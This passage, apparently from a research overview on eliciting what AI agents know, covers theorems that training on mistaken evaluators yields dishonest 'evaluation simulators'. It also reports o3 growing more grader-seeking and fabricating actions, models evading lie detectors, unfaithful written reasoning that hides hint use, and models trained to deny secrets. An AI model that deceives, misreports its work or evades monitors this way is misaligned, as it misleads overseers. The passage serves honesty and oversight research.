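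The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent with a small shortfall $\delta$ must have a nearly accurate model of its environment. The agent therefore assigns the true value a probability of at least $1 - k\delta$ for some constant $k$. When $k\delta$ is below one half, the agent cannot consider any other value more likely. This holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the state of the world and the answer changes nothing else that affects the reward. The purchasing agent's case may not meet the last condition, because a buyer who hears about a recall might return the valve.

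In practice the reward depends on what an evaluator thinks is true. Let $E$ be the evaluator's verdict on the correct answer, and let the agent earn 1 if its answer matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, from what the agent can see, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth:

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid Q, \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid Q, \mathbf{pa}^D)$$

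Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. To earn the most reward, the agent has to give the answer the evaluator scores highest instead of its own best guess when the two differ. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator. The term extends the idea of a human simulator to cases where the evaluator is a program.

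Suppose that the evaluator is right throughout a set $\mathcal{S}$ of training circumstances but would make a mistake in some circumstances outside $\mathcal{S}$. Suppose also that the training strategy is *indifferent*, which means that, for all the developers know, it may output any agent that is optimal on $\mathcal{S}$. Then, by Theorem 5.2, it may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the most likely truth and matching the evaluator, which lead to the same answers everywhere in $\mathcal{S}$ but different answers somewhere outside it.

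A simplified weather station illustrates the difference between the last two theorems. Each report contains a wind gauge's reading and a table of pressure data. The agent can work out from the pressure data whether it was windy, but the evaluator can't interpret the data and trusts the gauge. The gauge works in all 1,000 training reports.

| Reports | Gauge | Pressure data imply | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
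|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 in training | Wind | Wind | "Windy" | "Windy" |
| 400 in training | No wind | No wind | "Calm" | "Calm" |
| One after training, gauge jammed | No wind | Wind | "Windy" | "Calm" |

Both agents score 1,000 out of 1,000 in training, and only the later report separates them. This is the situation in Theorem 5.2.

Suppose the gauge had also jammed on 20 of the windy days in training. The evaluator would have marked "calm" as correct on those days, so the honest agent would have scored 980 and the simulator 1,000. Training would then favour the simulator, as in Theorem 5.1. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the gauge works but the evaluator presses the wrong key on 20 reports at random, neither agent can predict which ones, so both score 980.

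A developer who knew about jammed gauges could include some in training with the right labels, and the honest agent would then earn more reward. But she can't do this for failures nobody has thought of.

### How much the impossibility theorem assumes

The conclusion of Theorem 5.2 is close to its premise of indifference. If training may output any agent with a perfect training record, and an evaluation simulator has one, then training may output the simulator. The theorem adds that a simulator is always among the candidates, as long as the evaluator is fallible somewhere.

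Whether real training is equally likely to produce either of two networks with equal scores is an empirical question. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights, doesn't pick at random from the networks that fit the data, and may be far more likely to produce one than the other. Strictly, the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty only where developers have no reason to think their training is more likely to produce honest agents.

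The theorem also concerns only whether training is certain to produce an honest agent, not how likely it is to do so. It is compatible with training that produces one 999 times in 1,000 and with training that never does. Most engineers would be happy with 999 in 1,000, but they would need a way to estimate the rate, and honest and dishonest agents behave identically on every question the engineers can grade.

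Assuming that the developers and the agent use the same variables probably makes the problem look easier than it is. The vault's predictor might record what is at each point in space instead of having a variable for the diamond's location. An honest reporter could still translate that record into a location by checking every point for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that understands viruses and is questioned by people who explain flu by miasma, or bad air. If the AI has no variable for miasma, the formula for honesty can't be applied. Dropping the assumption wouldn't make evaluation simulators easier to rule out, but it would remove a premise of Theorem 4.1.

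### Does training favour honest agents in practice?

Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible at first that a reporter would most naturally answer by direct translation. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this hope in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, and for a model that already has a clear concept of truth, "say what is true" may be a simpler rule than an evaluator's particular mix of insight and error. They cite experiments in which strong models, trained on a weaker model's labels, corrected some of the weak model's mistakes.

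The strong models also copied other mistakes. Harris and colleagues think systematic errors are the most likely to persist, because they are simple too. Agreeing with the user, for example, is a very simple rule. In the weather station, repeating the gauge is simpler than working out the wind from pressure data, so a preference for simplicity would favour the simulator.

Harris and colleagues tested a remedy on a small open model that had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. The reward for endorsing a wrong answer varied, and sometimes exceeded the reward for rejecting it. Ordinary training left the rate of false agreement at 47.9%, about the same as before training. The remedy was to state in each prompt how suggestible the evaluator was, then test the model with prompts describing an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. This lowered the rate to 21.6% on average,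 though three of the nine runs didn't improve. The result is encouraging, but the task is easier than ELK because telling the truth earned the most reward in part of the training data, and the model could use the evaluator descriptions to identify that part.

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to follow its main answer with a confession, which is judged on honesty alone. Admitting to having cheated on a test raises the confession's reward and doesn't lower the answer's. OpenAI argues that honesty is "the path of least resistance" here, since telling the truth is easier than constructing an elaborate lie. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, a version of GPT-5 trained this way confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved.

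That is useful for catching misconduct, but at a rate of one half, a confession that reports no misconduct is weak evidence of good behaviour. The argument about elaborate lies also works best where the grader could catch a simple lie. In the vault example, the lie is just "yes, the diamond is safe", and checking it is as hard as checking the original plan.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a general drift towards honesty. A model that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' intentions look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy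 learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
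| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its leadership's wishes would have moved in the opposite direction. Continued training therefore made this model more responsive to the grader, as one would expect if pleasing graders works in many environments. The trend varied in strength across tasks, and the experiments measured what the model did, which may differ from how it answers questions about what it knows. Safety training might also change the result. The method still partly addresses the problem of identical behaviour, because an evaluator can keep the facts fixed, change what the agent thinks the evaluator wants, and see whether its answers change. Even this can fail, because some models recognised such a contrast as a test when they read about it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning instead for this reason.

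Honesty may also be less of a general trait in models than in people. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, training some mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning had nearly the same downstream effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew led to little dishonesty elsewhere. These results suggest that a few bad labels may do little harm. They also suggest that rewarding true statements on easy questions may not make a model much more honest on hard ones.

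Apparent successes in honesty training can also mislead. In the discussion of *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a researcher who had studied censored Chinese models reported that generic fine-tuning was about as effective as training for honesty. If almost any further training removes a model's trained dishonesty, a success is only weak evidence that honesty training in particular works.

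### Using more than the answers

Two reporters that give identical answers may still compute them differently, so a developer could choose between them by examining something other than their answers. Theorem 5.2 doesn't rule this out or show that it works, and attempts so far have run into difficulties.

Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties on a reporter's internal workings, including one on reporters that need the predictor's final output. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, whereas the human simulator needs the finished footage to work out what a person would notice. But suppose the robber first rigs the camera to always show a diamond, and only later decides whether to steal the real one. What the person will believe is then settled before what will happen to the diamond, so the dishonest answer is available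 earlier than the honest one and the penalty favours the human simulator.

A human simulator must contain a model of people, so another proposal is to be suspicious of any reporter that helps predict human answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that this also fails, because the reporter could store its model of people in a scrambled form that doesn't help predict them.

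The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that doesn't require an honest reporter. The developer uses only cases without tampering to look for the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond. She then checks whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a new plan. If it didn't, she would learn that something unusual was behind the footage, but not what the predictor knew about it.

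In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing the training data instead. They would record most text as somebody's claim, with its source and date, and record only measurements, computed results and proved statements as facts. Asking whether the diamond is in the vault would then take a different form from asking what a person would say about it. They specify what this sorting must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. The factual form would also have to keep its meaning for things nobody has measured, which again depends on generalising from easy questions to hard ones.

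Lie detectors, such as probes that read a model's activations, can provide feedback that its answers alone can't. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models using this feedback. Under one reinforcement learning method, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies or if training kept the model close enough to its original state.

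*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports a more favourable trend with model size when the detector sends suspicious answers to trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% in models with one billion weights to 14% in models with 405 billion. However, when the detector's training data differed from the model's fine-tuning data, the detector could flag so many honest answers that reviewing them all became impractical. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that detectors fine-tuned on lies by open models did poorly on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. They barely did better than models that were only prompted to look for lies.

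## What an agent's statements and written reasoning show

No known training method guarantees honest reports, but an investigator can still learn from an agent's statements. For example, the purchasing agent's manager can ask the agent whether it knew about the recall and how confident it is, and can read any reasoning it wrote before it ordered the valve.

### Asking the agent what it knew

If the agent would say "I had no record of a recall" whether or not it had one on Tuesday, the manager learns nothing from the answer.

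*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for treating a model's report on its own state as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the report inside the model, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own messages doesn't qualify. Finally, the model must represent that it is in that state. If an experimenter stimulates a model until it produces "I am thinking about love", the stimulation may have produced the word "love" without the model representing that it was thinking about love.

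The manager doesn't need the last two criteria. An agent that rereads its log and correctly reports when it opened the notice has answered her question without introspecting, and she can check the log herself.

When the manager questions the agent afterwards, its state also differs from the one that produced the order. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the activations at each word depend only on that word and the words before it. If the manager adds her question directly after the order, the activations for the earlier text stay the same, and the model can draw on them. But it now processes a longer text, which includes a question about a recall and a confirmation that doesn't mention one. An agent that overlooked the notice on Tuesday may find it after reading the question, and truthfully report that the notice is in its context. Once a summary has replaced that context,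 the agent has to use its files to infer what it knew, as an outsider would. If somebody saved the context, the manager can put each question to a fresh copy, so that earlier questions don't influence later answers.

Agents sometimes make things up to fill such gaps. In 2025 the research nonprofit Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it claimed actions it hadn't taken. When users questioned its made-up results, it defended them with more false details. It even claimed that "it uses an external MacBook Pro to perform computations", according to Transluce's account, quoted in Futurism.

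OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it misbehaved, and its confessions were more reliable. Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unreported. OpenAI found that almost all of these failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Honesty training can't help with information that the agent never registered, so it wouldn't lead an agent that overlooked the recall notice to report it.

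### Can a model observe its own states?

An agent's account of itself would be stronger evidence if the agent had privileged access, meaning it could detect states of its own that an outsider with the same text could not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for such access as mixed. For example, when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

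Lindsey tested for privileged access by adding a representation of a concept to a model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. He computed the representation by subtracting the model's activations on neutral text from its activations on text about the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In one example, the model reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

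Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the manager's problem. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation and asked Claude whether it had meant to write that word. Claude normally called the word an accident, but when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word, Claude answered that the word was intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the transcript, although Lindsey could alter that state to make Claude claim it had intended a word he had inserted.

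In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" three times out of four. In 30 runs without an injection, it reported none. Under injection, however, it also agreed with absurd suggestions, such as that it had the feeling of hands (29% of the time at one setting). Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is.

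Models may not even detect injected concepts as well as they seem to. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added runs that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when the instructions asked them to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which models seemed to report whether they relied on their own stored facts or on a text that contradicted them. Given a false claim that Rome is the capital of France, a model had to predict a measurement of how strongly its activations favoured each answer. A simple classifier predicted it at least as well as the model did, though it was given only representations of the names "France" and "Rome" from before the model had processed them in context. On one of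 the measurements for Gemma 3 27B, one such classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%. An investigator can apply the same control to an agent's report by checking whether someone else could have produced it from the visible text alone.

Some later results are more favourable. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that stops injecting a concept before asking about it, so the transcript is identical whether or not a concept was injected. When the model then chose among nine concepts, its answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about which one the experimenters had injected. Perfect answers would carry about 3.2 bits, so the model had only partial access to the content. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also keeps the visible text fixed while changing hidden states, and concludes that the model processes information about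 its state and regulates whether to express it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, though this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

So models probably have some access to their own states. But the signals they report in the injection experiments are strong and artificial, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how his results apply to natural conditions. It would be risky to infer from these results that an agent can tell whether one line in a long context influenced its order.

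### Stated confidence

An agent might add that it is 95% sure the valve is safe. For that number to be evidence, it has to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. A common test is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that guesses among four options and honestly states 25% confidence each time is right a quarter of the time, so it scores $0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$. If it states 90% confidence while still guessing, its score rises to 0.61.

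ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models scored worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

Fifty of the questions asked for facts that the models supposedly could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually stated 25% confidence on these, which amounts to guessing, but they were right far more often than that. The volunteer, who had one minute per question and internet access, got 28% right. The models may have had weak information that their stated confidence didn't reflect, or they may have picked up cues in the answer options.

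Small models' stated confidence is much less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion weights stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, although internal signals still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such models have an internal estimate of their accuracy, but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Adjusting the stated number to match that estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

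When a model states its confidence in an answer, it may have formed that confidence while answering, or it may make up a number when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They swapped the activations at the line break after an answer between a high-confidence run and a low-confidence run. The stated confidence moved towards that of the run the activations came from, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The model computes those activations before it reads the request for a rating, so it must have assessed its answer already. This is good evidence that a later question can recover an earlier state, at least for short answers that are still in the context. In the main experiments, the model gave its rating without any written reasoning.

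Even a well-calibrated confidence level indicates only how likely the answer is to be correct. An agent could be 95% sure that a valve is unsafe because it read the notice or because the make has a bad reputation, and the manager can't tell which from the percentage.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The reasoning from Tuesday comes from the context the agent had on Tuesday, unlike a reply given on Friday. If that reasoning quotes the recall notice, the agent had read the notice by then. It shows that the notice affected the order only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions the factors that influenced the decision. The manager also needs the full text, and some providers return only summaries.

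*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test of faithfulness by Chen and colleagues and extends it to 12 open models. The test adds a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model picks another option without the hint and C with it, the hint has presumably changed its answer. Chen and colleagues found that, in such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more but mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

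Young gave models 498 questions with six kinds of hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended little on model size but heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that said the model had given the same answer before.

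These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. Grading the same reasoning differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Almost any change to a prompt can make a model switch answers, so in some cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the model may have switched for an unrelated reason.

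The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A rougher count by keywords found references to it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, so there was little reason for a short answer to mention the hint. The gap still matters to a manager who sees only the agent's one-line confirmation.

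A model's activations may show an influence that its written reasoning leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which classifiers used a model's activations to predict whether it would use a hint. Classifiers applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that had read all the reasoning. Classifiers applied after the reasoning did better than the language model.

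The recall notice may have influenced the order even if the reasoning from Tuesday doesn't mention it. Similarly, an agent's awareness of being tested may influence its actions even if its reasoning doesn't mention the test.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Methods of questioning a model are hard to score because nobody can be certain what an ordinary model knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training three families of models to use a secret and deny knowing it.

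Each model in the first family gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but refuses to say it. The word appears nowhere in its training data or prompts, so the model had to infer it from example hints. A model in the second family receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in Polish, but won't reveal it. In the third family, the model answers as if every user were a woman, or in another version a man. It recommends the iron intake for that gender, for instance, but denies having any information about the user's gender.

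Before testing any method of questioning, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets. They asked the first model for a hint about any word it liked, gave the second model new encoded instructions, and asked the third 400 two-option questions whose correct answers depended on gender. The trained models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret. Without it, the original models performed at or near chance. The trained models had therefore used the secret in the sense that a knowledge claim requires, even though they denied having it.

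A smaller language model then played the auditor. It knew what type of secret to look for and received one exchange with the secret-keeper, sometimes with extra evidence. It had one guess at the word, five at the encoded instruction and one at the gender. For the instruction, the score measures how close the best guess came in meaning. When the exchange was a direct attempt to get the secret, the auditor scored as follows:

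| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| With the best white-box tool for each secret | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| With a reply whose opening the auditor's side wrote | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| With a user's message whose opening the auditor's side wrote | 7% | 97% | 98% |

In the last two rows, the model continues a text that leads towards the secret. Cywiński and colleagues included the version with the user's message because secrecy training may apply mainly to the model's role as an assistant. The white-box tools turn activations into lists of related words or short descriptions. They helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without activating the secret.

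Nearly every method failed to uncover the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that training had strongly suppressed that English word, and success improved when they had the model reveal it in another language. The word was much easier to guess from ordinary conversation. The auditor named it 42% of the time from a single exchange in which the model gave hints, and 85% of the time with the best white-box tool.

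Cywiński and colleagues also applied the tools to the original models, which had no secret, to check that the tools were detecting the secret and not just helping the auditor guess. Evidence from the original models did not improve the auditor's guesses about the secret word or the user's gender, and sometimes misled the auditor. It helped slightly with the encoded instruction, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

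They also corrected an error in their earlier draft, where the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations. The models' activations were therefore always biased towards the secret, which made the white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. The corrected training data contain ten times as much unrelated conversation as material about the secret.

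A secret from a single round of training may be easier to extract than one that develops over a long training process. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to avoid or misrepresent political topics. In ten replies per question, a small Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After further training on honesty, with no data about those topics, it revealed 73%. Having the model continue a user's message, the best method in the earlier study, did badly here, so an auditor who used only that method would have seriously underestimated what these models knew. No method eliminated all the false answers.

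The wording of the question mattered too. Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own reply as if another model had written it, and the model judged the reply's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model could. When they asked the small Qwen3 model to confess to inaccuracies in its last reply, it confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

### Why a specific disclosure counts for more than a denial

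A statement shifts the odds that the agent knew by the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{knew}\mid\text{statement})}{P(\text{did not}\mid\text{statement})} = \frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{knew})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{did not})} \times \frac{P(\text{knew})}{P(\text{did not})}$$

Suppose the manager starts with even odds that the agent has the notice's six-digit reference number, and the agent then gives that number. An agent that has it might give it half the time, while a guesser would give it one time in a million. The odds that the agent has the number are now 500,000 to 1.

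Suppose the agent denies having seen a notice. If an agent that had read the notice would deny it 80% of the time, and one that hadn't would always deny it, the denial lowers the probability that the agent read the notice only from 50% to 44%. If the agent would always deny it, whether or not it had read the notice, as the secret-keepers were trained to do, the probability doesn't change.

A disclosure is strong evidence when it includes a detail that appears neither in the question nor in an opening that the auditor wrote for the answer. A bare "yes, I knew" is much weaker, as the small Qwen3 model's false confessions suggest. The manager should also put the same questions to a copy of the agent that never had the notice, to see whether it gives the same detail. Even then, the number alone doesn't show that the agent had it by Tuesday. A denial gains weight only if the manager can show that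 agents known to have read the notice usually admit it under the same questioning.

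## Probing a model's activations for encoded knowledge

An agent can leave a recall notice out of its answers, but the notice can only have affected those answers through the model's activations. Anyone who has the weights and a saved copy of Tuesday's context can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences, by running the context through the model again. People can't read activations directly, so to find out whether they carry a particular piece of information, researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from them.

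### How to build a linear probe

Suppose an investigator wants a probe that separates true statements from false ones. She would take these steps:

1. Collect statements she can label, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Japan" (false).
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word. If the layer has 4,000 numbers, each statement becomes a list of 4,000 numbers.
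3. Fit a direction, which gives each of those numbers a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. Test the probe on statements it hasn't seen, preferably about other subjects.

A common way to fit the direction is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. For activations $h$, a direction $w$ and a constant $b$, the probe's estimate that the statement is true is

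$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The simpler difference-in-means method finds a direction by subtracting the average activations of the false statements from the average for the true ones. Suppose a layer had only two activations. Two true statements give (5, 1) and (3, 3), which average (4, 2), and two false ones give (2, 1) and (0, 3), which average (1, 2). The direction is (3, 0). The point halfway between the averages, (2.5, 2), scores 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, so the probe classifies anything above 7.5 as true. A new statement at (3.5, 9) scores 10.5 and is classified as true. Its second activation doesn't affect the score because the true and false training statements had the same average for that activation.

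Researchers rarely know in advance which layer to probe, so they commonly train a separate probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on questions set aside for this choice. *LUMOS* (2026) does this by selecting the probe with the highest AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

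For the recalled valve, the investigator needs a probe that detects whether the context shows that the part on order is under recall. She could write 1,000 contexts similar to Tuesday's, half with a recall notice for the part on order and half with a notice for some other part. Every context would contain a notice, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting one. After testing the probe on new part numbers and new wording, she would apply it to the activations from Tuesday's context at the point where the agent placed the order. A high score would be evidence that the model had encoded the link between the notice and the order.

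### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The best-known use of probes to measure knowledge is the study by Gekhman and colleagues, who compared what models hold in their weights with what their word probabilities reveal. For each question, their score $K$ is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}$$

Take the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", with two correct answers, since George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, and three wrong ones. The scores here are invented:

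| Answer | Correct? | External score | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | Yes | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Jane Austen | No | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Charlotte Brontë | No | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Thomas Hardy | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. The external score ranks "George Eliot" above all three wrong answers but "Mary Ann Evans" above only "Thomas Hardy", so $K$ is 4/6, or 0.67. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly, so its $K$ is 1. The relative gap is 50%, because 1 is 50% more than 0.67.

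Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores. The first was the probability that the model would produce the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability that the model would answer yes. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question followed by the answer.

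The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. The training data paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the same model had produced. If the data had included questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to recognise unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers.

The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The test questions asked for facts that are hard to guess: who someone had married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer from their dataset if it was missing from a model's 1,000 attempts, which happened for 64% of the questions. Another language model graded the answers and, judging by a hand check of 1,080 grades, was right more than 99% of the time.

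The probe had a higher $K$ than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its advantage over the best external score averaged 40%, and was smallest for Llama and largest for Gemma. Asking the model to check an answer always worked better than measuring how likely it was to produce that answer, so models can recognise some answers that they would rarely write.

On 9% of questions, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct but the model never produced it. Bad luck in sampling might partly explain this, but a stricter count, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, still found 7.2% of questions. One example is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never wrote "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo"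 above all four wrong answers, while the best external score ranked only five of the eight correct-wrong pairs correctly.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always in the list.

The probe can score "Volvo Buses" only from the activations for a text that contains that answer, and the model never wrote such a text. The result is therefore evidence that the fact was stored in the weights, but it doesn't show that the model had encoded the fact when it answered "BMW".

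### How hidden is hidden knowledge?

Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as knowledge that an internal score detects and no external score does, but they could test only a few external scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for the point at which the information gets lost. They gave models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked for YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made the other half invalid.

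The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions very well, even for forms of argument the probe had not been trained on. A much simpler quantity, the margin, did too. The margin is the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
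| Written answers that were correct | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The model outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. If valid conclusions had margins around 6 and invalid ones around 4, it would output YES for all of them, though a threshold of 5 would separate them perfectly. The smallest model had a similar problem. Using a single corrected threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The largest model failed because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO.

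Villuri and colleagues conclude that most "hidden" knowledge is in the output scores, and that only a small remainder requires access to activations. An investigator who can see word probabilities but not activations would therefore still be able to find most of it.

However, a shifted threshold can't explain the gap in $K$, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. The external score based on checking answers also already uses a kind of margin. The wording of the check may matter more. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, one model's margin ranked the conclusions in nearly reverse order, with an AUC of 0.03. Gekhman and colleagues also asked for a letter, so a better prompt might have narrowed their gap. Obscure facts about record labels may also be harder to express than the validity of an argument.

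A probe may also detect something any reader could see in the text. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, then predicted whether these were correct from ten features of the visible text, such as length and format. For the four-billion-parameter model, these features gave an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The short names in Gekhman and colleagues' study offer fewer such cues.

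Other comparisons test whether a probe detects anything specific to the model it examines. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's activations for the same questions. If both predict equally well whether the first model will answer correctly, they may be detecting only which questions are hard. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts but none for mathematics.

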